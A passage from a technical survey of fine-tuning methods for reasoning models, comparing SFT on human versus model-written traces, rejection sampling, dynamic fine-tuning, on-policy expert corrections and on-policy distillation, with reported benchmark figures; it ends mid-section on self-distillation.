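Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested this assumption by comparing reasoning traces from different sources. People wrote one set. For two others, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, made 64 attempts at each problem, and the researchers picked one attempt with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. They also had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions. Then they fine-tuned smaller models on each set separately. The best scores during training, in percent, included these (MBPP is a set of short programming tasks):

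| Student | Test | Human | Human, paraphrased | Model, right answer | Model, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | MATH500 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma 9B | MATH500 | 30 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma 2B | GSM-8K | 29 | – | 38 | 40 |
| Llama 8B | GSM-8K | 39 | – | 58 | 59 |
| Llama 8B | MBPP | 40 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen 1.5B | MBPP | 28 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a trace with a wrong answer still contains many sound steps. They read ten of Gemma-2-27B's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. The second is that the larger model's traces are closer to what Gemma 2B would write itself. At the start of training, Gemma 2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human traces and about 0.58 on the larger model's, whether the answers were right or wrong.

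The paraphrasing experiment was meant to isolate the effect of closeness to the model's own writing, but it does so only weakly. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. In the paper's printed example, the paraphrase also explains more than the original and ends with the set phrase that the test prompt requires. Clearer wording or a better format may account for part of the gain.

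Correctness still mattered when traces were equally close to what the student would write. The researchers asked Gemma-2-27B for solutions full of invented formulas. Gemma 2B's starting loss on these was 0.59, almost the same as on the right-answer traces, but after training on them it scored 8% on MATH500 instead of 23%. When only a quarter of the traces were this bad, it scored 18%. On Countdown, where a solution must reach an exact number, students scored 34% to 38% after training on right-answer traces and 16% to 21% after training on wrong-answer traces.

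The human traces were also a weak baseline. With four worked examples in the prompt and no training, Gemma 2B scored 17% on MATH500 and Llama scored 39% on GSM-8K, the same as after SFT on human solutions. Qwen 1.5B, which started out much better at mathematics, gained little on MATH500 from any kind of trace, and human traces worked as well as the others. The GSM-8K training sets had only 594 examples each, and the scores above are the best that each student reached on the test itself. On average, Llama did slightly worse on MATH500 with Gemma's wrong-answer traces (15%) than with human ones (17%).

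### A lower loss and a worse student

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found a case where the text that was easier to fit taught less. They collected two correct traces for each of about 500,000 mathematics problems, one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The students' training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the R1 traces and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. Their average accuracy on five sets of competition problems went the other way:

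| Student | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |

Neither more training nor a higher limit on output length removed the difference.

An average loss can mislead because most tokens in a long trace are routine. After training, about 75% of the tokens in the R1 traces had a loss below 0.1. On words where the reasoning turns, such as "perhaps", "thus" and "wait", the average losses for the two sources were similar, at 1.5 and 1.8. R1's traces simply contained more easy text around those words. (Before training, when the loss reflects the data-model gap, the averages on the same words were 3.5 and 4.1.)

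The two teachers also reasoned differently. In R1's traces, 33% of steps proposed a new idea, compared with 23% for gpt-oss, and R1 more often followed one proposal with another instead of working it out. Students trained on R1's traces did the same, spending much of their output on ideas they soon dropped. When Li and colleagues discarded the half of R1's traces with the most words like "perhaps" and "alternatively", Qwen3 8B's score rose from 57.4% to 59.6%. When they kept only that half, it fell to 56.2%. Discarding the longest fifth instead lowered the score to 54.5%, so the gain didn't come from shorter traces. But 59.6% is below the 62.7% reached by training on gpt-oss's traces, so switching between ideas explains only part of the difference.

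But gpt-oss isn't always the better teacher. Motif Technologies (2025) reported in *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* that adding gpt-oss traces cut a model's LiveCodeBench score from 52% to 34%, while traces from seed-oss-36b raised it to 64%. The company hypothesizes that gpt-oss's style of reasoning was too different from its own model's. Yu and colleagues warn that many findings of this kind are correlational, because changing the teacher can also change the length and structure of the traces.

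Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, propose a finer measure of closeness than the loss. They score each token by

$$\varphi_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + H_t,$$

where H_t is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the surprise it should expect at that position. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.05. If the model was spreading its probability evenly over 20 options, φ is zero and the token is unremarkable. If the model had put 0.95 on one other token, φ is about −2.8, which suggests that someone else wrote the text.

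The score averages zero on a model's own samples and is usually lower on other text. Zhang and colleagues found that most tokens in other writers' text have ordinary scores and that a few outliers, which they link to conjunctions and transitional words, lower the average. The score can miss a mismatch, though. If the model gives "Subtract" and "Remove" a probability of one half each, a teacher that always writes "Subtract" still scores zero on that word every time.

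### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to get text close to the model's own is to let the model write it. Rejection sampling does this in a loop:

1. Sample several solutions to each problem from the current model.
2. Compare the final answers with the known ones.
3. Throw away the solutions with wrong answers.
4. Fine-tune on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new model, or stop.

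*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was an early method for training a model on its own reasoning. As *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes, it requires questions and answers but no written reasoning for them. The prompt included a few worked examples for the model to follow. When the model failed a problem, STaR gave it the right answer and prompted it for reasoning that led there. The model was then trained on these solutions along with the ones it had got right unaided.

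Rejection sampling can't teach a model much about problems it never solves. STaR did not work with GPT-2 even on arithmetic, because the model had too few successes to learn from. Newer models can also leave many problems unsolved. With 64 attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, Qwen 1.5B got a right answer to 5,264, Llama 8B to 3,497 and Gemma 2B to only 1,295, according to Chandra and colleagues. More attempts would help with some of the rest, since a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has about an even chance of failing all 64. But the compute needed rises quickly, and the data will still lean towards easy problems.

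A trace can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer traces from each of two models, and judged four of Gemma-2-27B's and two of Qwen 14B's to be fundamentally flawed. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six if English and at least one of the two mathematics courses are compulsory. The trace counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times and missed the other six, so it still got the correct total, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The filter accepts such a trace, and SFT then makes its steps more probable.

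Zelikman and colleagues found this problem worst on questions that are easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions. STaR's hints add to the risk, since a model that has seen the answer can work backwards from it to build an argument. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR also often harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### Rewriting demonstrations

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, use human solutions to fill in what rejection sampling leaves out. They applied three steps to about 48,000 NuminaMath problems:

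1. The model attempts each problem ten times. If any attempt is right, one right attempt, chosen at random, replaces the human solution.
2. If all ten fail, the model reads the human solution and tries ten more times, with instructions to solve the problem in its own way. Again, one right attempt goes into the training set.
3. If those fail too, the human solution stays.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of the problems unaided and another 24% after reading the solution. The remaining 16% kept their original solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shares were 56%, 34% and 10%. On five mathematics tests, SFT on the original solutions raised Qwen's average only from 21.7% to 23.2% and lowered Llama's from 15.4% to 11.4%. SFT on the rewritten set raised the averages to 30.3% and 19.1%. Since NuminaMath's solutions often skip steps, rewriting probably made them better as well as closer to what the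 model would have written.

The second step narrowed the gap less than one might expect. When Qwen solved the problem unaided, its solution had an average log-probability of −83, compared with −184 for the human solution. When it had to read the human solution first, the average rose only from −281 for the human solution to −259 for Qwen's own. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that text written with the answer in view can look like the model's own style to a person and still be improbable for the model when it cannot see the answer.

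Their remedy, Hinted Decoding, combines two predictions from the same model at every token. One prediction, p_hint, comes from the model with the answer in its prompt, and the other, p_plain, from the model without it. They combine as

$$\log p = (1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{hint}} + \lambda \log p_{\text{plain}},$$

up to a constant, where λ grows from 0 to 1 with the entropy of the hinted prediction. If the hinted model is unsure, the choice is probably one of style, so the plain model has more influence. If the hinted model is certain, the token is more likely to matter for correctness, and the hint dominates.

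After the reasoning ends, the plain model writes the final answer alone. This switch prevents the hint from putting a right answer after reasoning that pointed to a different one, so faulty reasoning tends to produce a wrong answer, which a filter can catch. The preprint of *Towards On-Policy SFT* reports that Hinted Decoding and a modified loss together surpassed DPO and SimPO, two forms of preference optimization, but the conference abstract reports only that they were on par with them.

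### Fresh samples or a fixed set

Because a model's own samples become off-policy as it trains, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, draw new ones throughout training. They arrived at this method by simplifying RL. To raise the expected reward r, RL follows the policy gradient,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right].$$

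If RL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer within a length limit and 0 for everything else, and omits GRPO's group average and its usual penalty on drift, it becomes SFT on fresh, filtered samples. Failures contribute nothing to the update, and each success contributes exactly what it would under SFT. Apart from the length limit, this is close to the 1–0 Reinforce method that retained old skills well in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment.

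Anhao Zhao and colleagues trained two R1-distilled models to produce shorter reasoning, with the limit set at 3,500 tokens. Across five mathematics tests, the smaller model's average output fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The larger model's average output fell from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%.

To test whether fresh samples mattered, Anhao Zhao and colleagues also generated the data for 50 updates at a time, trained on that fixed set for one pass, and repeated this for seven rounds. They kept the filter and the number of problems the same. On MATH500, this version shortened the larger model's answers only modestly and made it much less accurate. Chen and colleagues had avoided most forgetting by refreshing the data once per pass, so how often the data needs refreshing seems to depend on the task.

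The simpler loss does not make training robust. When the researchers sampled at a lower temperature, which favours tokens that are already likely, the answers became too short and accuracy fell, sometimes to the point of collapse. Training also collapsed after about 250 updates when they divided each answer's loss by its length, which gives short answers extra weight.

Repeated sampling might also narrow the range of solutions. If 5% of a model's right answers use an unusual method, four right answers will all miss it 81% of the time, and training on them can make the method rarer. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that such rare methods help with new subjects. Yu and colleagues mention a similar collapse of diversity when developers rewrite data with fixed templates.

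Anhao Zhao and colleagues measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in several attempts, and saw no sign of narrowing. The share went from 73.5% to 73.6% for the smaller model and from 84.6% to 85.7% for the larger. This is only indirect evidence, because a model can solve the same number of problems with fewer methods.

### Reweighting the tokens

All these methods need a way to check answers. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which works without one. DFT leaves the demonstrations unchanged and gives less weight to improbable tokens.

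The idea comes from rewriting the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. For a demonstration y*, the SFT gradient is −∇log π(y*|x), which involves no sampling. We can still write it as an average over the model's own responses, if we count only the responses identical to y* and divide by their probability:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

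The model samples y* with probability π(y*|x), and the division cancels that probability, so the two expressions are equal. Comparison with the policy gradient above shows that SFT is RL with a reward of 1/π(y*|x) for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for anything else, including other correct solutions. This reward is larger when the model is less likely to produce the demonstration.

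Yongliang Wu and colleagues blame this reward for unstable training and poor generalization. The algebra alone doesn't prove that, because a response with a huge reward is also one that the model would hardly ever sample, and the two effects cancel on average. What the derivation does suggest is a correction, which is to multiply by the probability again so that every demonstration earns a reward of 1. The probability of a whole response is too tiny for this to work, and a version that used it left the model no better than before training. DFT therefore applies the correction to each token:

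$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big]\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\right].$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the bracketed probability as a fixed number. Since π∇log π equals ∇π, DFT in effect raises the probability of each demonstrated token, whereas SFT raises its logarithm. The difference shows in how hard an update pushes on the token's raw score, the number that the network converts into a probability:

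| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Unlike SFT, DFT pushes hardest where the model is undecided, and it mostly gives up on the least likely tokens.

In the main experiment, DFT beat SFT on average for all five models that the researchers trained on 100,000 NuminaMath problems. For one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they also tried rejection sampling, with four attempts at each of 100,000 problems and about 140,000 right answers to train on. The model averaged 15.9% on five mathematics tests before training, and afterwards:

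| Training text | SFT loss | DFT loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| The model's own right answers | 24.0% | 35.4% |

Here, changing the loss helped more than changing the text. Making both changes beat the researchers' GRPO run, which scored 32.0%. Shiwan Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where DFT scored 36.6% on the human solutions and 42.0% on the rewritten ones.

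Part of DFT's lead may come from how these tests sampled answers. They drew each token with the probability the model gave it, so a model that spreads its probability widely makes more random slips. Yongliang Wu and colleagues show that DFT pushes many token probabilities towards the extremes, which would reduce such slips even if the reasoning were no better. Repeating the tests with each model always choosing its most probable token would show how much of the lead remains.

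DFT also does badly when the model has something new to learn. On factual questions about Wikipedia articles, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model assigns a low probability to facts it hasn't learned, so DFT hardly trains on them.

Teaching new reasoning habits could pose the same problem. In Li and colleagues' traces, the tokens with the highest loss often came where the reasoning changes direction, and DFT gives those tokens the least weight. This may do little harm with NuminaMath's short solutions, where the tokens that DFT left at low probability were mostly commas and words like "the" and "let". Harm is more likely with long traces that teach a model to check its work. Yu and colleagues point out that probability alone cannot distinguish a difficult step from noise.

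Zhang and colleagues' modified loss, In-Distribution Finetuning, is meant to separate them by using φ alongside the probability. A token then keeps more of its weight if the model had spread its probability over many possible next tokens. But suppose a model has just written "58 rolls left" in the baker's problem and puts almost all its probability on dividing by 4 next. If the demonstration continues with "wait" instead, that token has a low probability and a very low φ, so both methods would give the correction almost no weight.

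## How can a teacher supervise the model's own attempts?

Rejection sampling doesn't help a student model with problems it never solves, and methods that reweight demonstrations still train it on prefixes it didn't write. A teacher that responds to the student's own attempts can help with both limitations. In the simplest arrangement, the student starts a task and the teacher finishes it.

### An expert takes over

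In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer describes this arrangement for software agents, models that fix bugs by reading files, editing code and running tests over many turns. Each action and its result become part of the prefix, so an agent that opens the wrong file early may spend the rest of the task in situations the expert never reached.

Lauffer's team measured how far student agents stray from the expert. They used a text-embedding model to convert the history up to each turn into a vector, then compared the students' vectors with the expert's. The difference grew over the course of a task, even for students fine-tuned on the expert's runs, and a student with 32 billion parameters strayed about as far as one with 7 billion. Repeated runs by the expert stayed close together, so the growth wasn't just the natural variety of long tasks.

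DAgger would ask the expert for one action in every state the student reaches. With agents this is expensive, because the expert has to process the whole history afresh each time. Single actions also don't add up to a finished repair that a set of tests could check. On-policy expert corrections avoid both difficulties:

1. The student starts the task and works up to some turn, for example one chosen at random.
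2. The expert takes over, with the student's history as its context, and finishes the task.
3. The developers discard runs whose code fails the tests, and runs with obvious bad habits, such as repeating the same action.
4. The student trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss, which covers only the expert's turns.

The student's turns stay in the prefix but do not count towards the loss, because training on them lowered performance. Wu and colleagues used a similar arrangement when they inserted errors into arithmetic traces, but here the mistakes are the student's own.

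*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* reports relative improvements of 14% for the 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for the larger one over ordinary imitation on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in public software. Mixing corrections with complete expert runs worked best, so the ordinary demonstrations were still useful.

Training the student on its own complete runs often made it worse, even though every run in the training set had passed the tests. The good results of rejection sampling in mathematics may therefore not carry over. A run can fix the bug and still contain twenty pointless file reads, and SFT makes those more probable too. Lauffer found that simple filters against such behaviour were essential for stable training.

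### Scoring every token

In on-policy distillation the teacher writes nothing. It scores the student's text, as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that response once and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a score, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.
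5. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

In symbols, with π_T for the teacher and s_t for the prefix before position t, the score of the token at that position is

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The average score over the tokens the student might write at that position is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising the average brings the student closer to the teacher on the student's own prefixes.

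In the baker's problem, suppose the student writes "58" after "84 − 36 =". If the student gave that token a probability of 0.04 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is log(0.001/0.04), or about −3.7. If the student had instead written "48", with a probability of 0.95 from the student and 0.998 from the teacher, the score would have been about +0.05. The next line, "58 ÷ 4 = 14.5", may get a score near zero, because the arithmetic is correct and it follows naturally from the line before.

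Thinking Machines shows this in a real response. A small Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that they melt. The teacher's scores penalized the words that began each wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole response a single low score, without locating the mistake.

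A low score does not indicate what the student should write instead. Song and Zheng explain that when an update pushes one token down, it raises the raw scores (logits) of the others in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. If the student almost never writes "wait" after a faulty line, penalizing its usual continuation will hardly make "wait" more likely. This is one reason developers normally run SFT first. SFT can introduce behaviour that the student would not have sampled, and on-policy distillation can then reinforce that behaviour where the teacher scores it highly.

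The method combines DAgger's use of the learner's own states with older work on distillation. Two papers from 2023 adapted this combination to language models. Agarwal and colleagues' version lets developers choose how much of the training text the student generates and which divergence to minimize. In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues minimized the reverse KL over whole responses, so each token's training signal also depends on the scores of later tokens. Thinking Machines trains each token only on its own score, because including later scores did not improve results in practice.

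Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a low reverse KL always means the teacher would probably have behaved the same way. But a low reverse KL doesn't guarantee good text. Song and Zheng report that MiniLLM needed safeguards, including some sampling from the teacher and a correction for length. Without them, the reverse KL could keep falling while the student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless text. After a meaningless prefix, the teacher may also predict more meaningless text.

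### Gains and costs in mathematics

The best-known evidence for the method comes from the Qwen team's technical report on Qwen3, which Thinking Machines quotes. All three rows concern the same kind of student, first after SFT on teacher text and then after one of two further stages:

| Training | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
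| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored better at a tenth of the cost. The comparison presumably excludes the cost of training the teacher, which a developer without a strong model of their own would also have to cover.

Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment, starting from the 8-billion-parameter model that SFT on 400,000 prompts had brought to 60% on AIME24. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates, using some 77,000 prompts. They compared the computation with that of two other routes, neither of which they ran:

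| Route to about 70% | Computation, relative to distillation | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 1 | measured run |
| SFT on 2 million prompts | 9, or 30 if the teacher's writing counts | extrapolated from the SFT curve |
| Reinforcement learning | about the same as SFT | assumed from Qwen's GPU hours |

The SFT estimate assumes that scores keep rising with the logarithm of the number of prompts, which may be optimistic about SFT. The compute estimate uses Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but the reported run used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the base model used as the student, so the run shows a way to reproduce existing training with little compute.

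Another experiment supports the same conclusion without extrapolation. Thinking Machines trained a base model with 70 updates of reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten updates and, by their estimate, with 50 to 100 times less computation. They suggest that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for successful strategies, which distillation can skip once the teacher has found them. A student trained on only one mathematics prompt approached its teacher's AIME24 score after 20 updates, each using 256 new attempts. Because the attempts differed, the one prompt produced many different prefixes.

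Other laboratories also use the method. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names two Chinese model families, MiMo and GLM-5, alongside Qwen3. Song and Zheng's survey cites DeepSeek-V4 as an example of how developers handle the computation required for teachers to score so much text.

### The teacher on unfamiliar ground

On-policy distillation removes the student's exposure bias but moves the problem to the teacher, which must now predict what follows text it did not write. Wang and colleagues call this reversed exposure bias. They tested two teachers on text written by a much smaller student with 4 billion parameters, and both teachers gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. Wang and colleagues concluded that the teachers mostly suppress the student's tokens and rarely encourage them.

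That measurement is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, though. On the student's own samples, the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities is the reverse KL, which is never negative. Even a teacher with perfect advice would show the same gap. Wang and colleagues also found that as traces got longer, the teacher's predictions after student text differed more from its predictions after its own text. As with their similar measurement of the student, this doesn't show that the predictions were worse.

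Li and colleagues tested the teacher's ability more directly. They took student solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points. A teacher that could discard a bad start and solve the problem again would have kept more of its advantage. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave models wrong drafts. Solutions this long probably come from problems the student struggled with, so the decline may be smaller on typical text.

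Long responses also made training unstable. When Li and colleagues varied the maximum length, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training tended to collapse in its later stages. At 15,000, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of responses, then progressively closer to the beginning.

Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) found in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* that a student can learn from feedback on late tokens, at least within the first 4,096 tokens. They took a fixed set of attempts at one problem, divided each into four blocks, and trained a student on one block at a time. Training on the last block closed 92% of the gap between the student's and the teacher's log-probabilities in that block, about the same share as training on the first block closed in the first block. It also closed between 54%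 and 67% of the gap in the other three blocks.

Much of the late feedback therefore repeats what the student can learn from earlier text. This would explain why longer responses bring diminishing gains. But the experiment measured agreement with the teacher, so it doesn't show that late feedback is correct. It also didn't reach the lengths at which Li and colleagues saw training collapse. The lesson for developers is to shorten most responses, but not all. When Yao and colleagues drew a random length limit for each batch, the student did slightly better in mathematics than with full-length responses, and each update took about 45% as much compute.

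### Why a stronger teacher may not help

A higher-scoring model is not necessarily a better teacher. Li and colleagues paired small students with different teachers, several from the students' own model families. JustRL is a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model with further reinforcement learning, and Skywork-OR1 is the 7-billion-parameter version with similar training.

| Student | Teacher | Result |
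|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | R1-distilled 7B | little or no gain |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | Skywork-OR1 7B | large gain |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | JustRL 1.5B | over 80% of the gap to the teacher closed |
| JustRL 1.5B | R1-distilled 1.5B | fell back to its level before RL |
| JustRL 1.5B | R1-distilled 7B | fell back to about the same level |

In the last row, the larger teacher made the student worse despite scoring slightly higher than it. Both R1-distilled models had learned from the same kind of data. Li and colleagues infer that, for the purpose of training the student, the two models' predictions were nearly the same, and that the larger one had little new to teach. The teachers that helped had gained something extra through reinforcement learning. Size alone can't explain the pattern, since one 7-billion-parameter teacher helped and the other didn't.

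Their other condition is that student and teacher reason in compatible ways. They measured this by the overlap between the two models' most probable next tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned more from a teacher produced by reinforcement learning on a base model than from an instruction-tuned teacher with similar scores. Its overlap with the better teacher was higher from the start. In a successful run the overlap rose from 72% to 91%, while in failing runs it stayed flat. Training only on tokens that were likely under both models worked as well as training on all the student's likely tokens.

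"New knowledge" is harder to check in advance than overlap. Li and colleagues inferred it from how the teachers were trained and how well distillation worked. A teacher's scores can also look promising even when distillation fails. The failing 7-billion-parameter teacher gave correct responses higher average scores than wrong ones, and separated the two about as well as the successful teacher did. Li and colleagues suspect that its token scores pulled the student in conflicting directions and largely cancelled out, but did not test this.

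SFT is a partial remedy. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base student on 200,000 of the instruction-tuned teacher's responses before starting on-policy distillation, the overlap started higher and the final results were better. The comparison run did not include this extra training, which may account for some of the improvement. Still, demonstrations seem to prepare a student to use feedback that it otherwise could not.

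### Averaging the advice of several teachers

A student may have more than one teacher, for example a specialist in each subject. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what the two directions of KL then lead to. If teacher i has weight w_i and the weights add up to 1, the ideal students are

$$\pi_{\text{forward}}(y) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(y), \qquad \pi_{\text{reverse}}(y) \propto \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

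Forward KL, the SFT direction, takes an ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities. Reverse KL multiplies the probabilities together and rescales the result, which gives a geometric average. Suppose there are two possible answers and two teachers with equal weight. The formulas give the student these probabilities of answering correctly:

| Expert | Other teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
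| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

In the top row the other teacher is uncertain, and reverse KL keeps more of the expert's confidence than forward KL does. In the second case the other teacher is confidently wrong. The geometric averages used by reverse KL are then √(0.9 × 0.001) = 0.03 for the right answer and √(0.1 × 0.999) = 0.32 for the wrong one. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the right answer a probability of 0.09, so a confidently wrong teacher can almost cancel the expert. Under forward KL, the expert contributes 0.45 to the right answer's probability regardless of the other teacher.

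A misleading teacher needs to be more extreme when it has less weight than the expert. If an expert with 90% of the weight gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, a teacher with the other 10% would have to give it about 10⁻¹⁸ to bring the student down to even odds. That seems impossible for a single token, but if the right and wrong responses are each 1,000 tokens long, the teacher only has to give the right one about 4% less probability per token, on average, than the wrong one.

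Di and colleagues extend the result to distillation from a single model by treating the student's starting policy as another teacher. The benefit in the top row may help explain why models trained with on-policy methods often forget less, and a badly matched teacher may do so much damage partly because of the danger in the bottom row.

They also found a problem with long responses. Suppose an expert opens correctly 99% of the time. After the right opening, it gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.99 at every step, and after the wrong opening, it picks between the two at random. If a second teacher with 10% of the weight always picks at random, the reverse-KL student opens correctly 98% of the time when the response is one token long, 85% of the time at 40 tokens, and less than half the time from 68 tokens on. This happens because the geometric average gives each unlikely response slightly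 more weight, and random picks after a wrong opening produce many different unlikely responses.

This last result assumes training that takes whole responses into account, as MiniLLM does. The simpler version scores each token without considering what may follow, so it should largely avoid this effect. The collapse that Li and colleagues observed on long responses therefore probably has another cause.

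### Going back, or correcting one step at a time

If a teacher gives poor advice after a bad prefix, it could intervene before the prefix goes bad. Wang and colleagues do this with a method called MOTAB. The teacher computes a value for each step the student writes, which is the average probability it gives the tokens (a geometric mean). The step passes if this value reaches a limit,

$$\gamma = \gamma_0\, e^{-\alpha H},$$

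where H is the teacher's uncertainty about the step, and γ₀ and α are settings. The limit is looser where several continuations are reasonable.

When a step fails, MOTAB goes back to the step where the value fell most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it. Suppose that after "84 rolls" the student subtracts wrongly and writes "58 rolls left", then "58 ÷ 4 = 14.5", and fails only on "so the baker fills 14.5 bags". The value fell most sharply at "58 rolls left", so the teacher takes over after "84 rolls" and subtracts correctly. The training text keeps the student's faulty lines, adds a word such as "However", and then gives the teacher's version. This can teach the student to turn back after its own mistakes, and the teacher never has to continue from them.

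A 4-billion-parameter student trained using MOTAB, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, solved 34% of AIME24 problems per attempt, compared with 21% after SFT. The best competing method, in which the teacher replaces doubtful steps as the student writes them, reached 27.5%. MOTAB's score fell to 31% without the backtracking and to 32% without the student's faulty lines in the training text. Differences this small are uncertain, because the test had only 30 problems, with eight attempts at each.

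However, MOTAB did about as well as on-policy distillation. In a test with a smaller student and a Qwen3-8B teacher, MOTAB scored 33.8% on AIME24, 31.7% on AIME25 and 79.0% on MATH500. A version of on-policy distillation that compares several likely tokens at each position scored 32.9%, 30.4% and 79.2%. If reversed exposure bias were the main obstacle at this scale, avoiding it should have helped more. MOTAB does need less memory, and it works when the student and teacher divide text into tokens differently.

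In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the student first finishes its attempt. The teacher then writes its own version of each step, given everything the student wrote before that step. The student's attempt stays unchanged, and the student trains on all the teacher's versions with the SFT loss. This is ordinary SFT if the entire response counts as one step, and on-policy distillation with forward KL if each step is a single token.

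A teacher that writes a whole step can make a complete correction. After the student writes "58 rolls left", the teacher can write "Wait, 84 − 36 is 48, so 48 rolls are left". The student then trains on all of this, even if it would never have started a line with "wait" itself. Developers also need only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, which many companies don't reveal for their models.

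Sun and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld's household tasks, with a student of 3 billion parameters and a teacher of 7 billion. The figures are percentages of completed tasks:

| Training | Familiar settings | New settings | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT | 32 | 25 | 5 |
| On-policy distillation | 66 | 60 | 11 |
| Step-level distillation | 84 | 82 | 11 |
| (Teacher) | 86 | 77 | 7 |

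All the results except the paper's own come from an earlier paper, so details of the training may differ. Even so, the gap between SFT and both on-policy methods is large, as one would expect in a task where every action changes what comes next.

In the mathematics experiments, the student and teacher each had 4 billion parameters, and the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning. The student's average score over four competitions rose from 15.4% to 47.7% with on-policy distillation and to 57.7% with the step-level method. The teacher scored 46.0%, and a student that imitates its teacher would not normally beat it by 12 points. One likely reason is that the teacher always chose its most probable tokens when writing corrections, while test answers were sampled at random. As with DFT, part of the lead may come from fewer random errors rather than better reasoning.

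Unlike the step-level method and the token scores, on-policy expert corrections include a check that the teacher is right, because the student is not trained on runs that fail the tests.

### The same model as teacher

A developer who has no stronger model can create a teacher by giving the student extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the student has a worked solution in its prompt, or a successful attempt together with error messages. This copy scores the responses that the student writes without such help:

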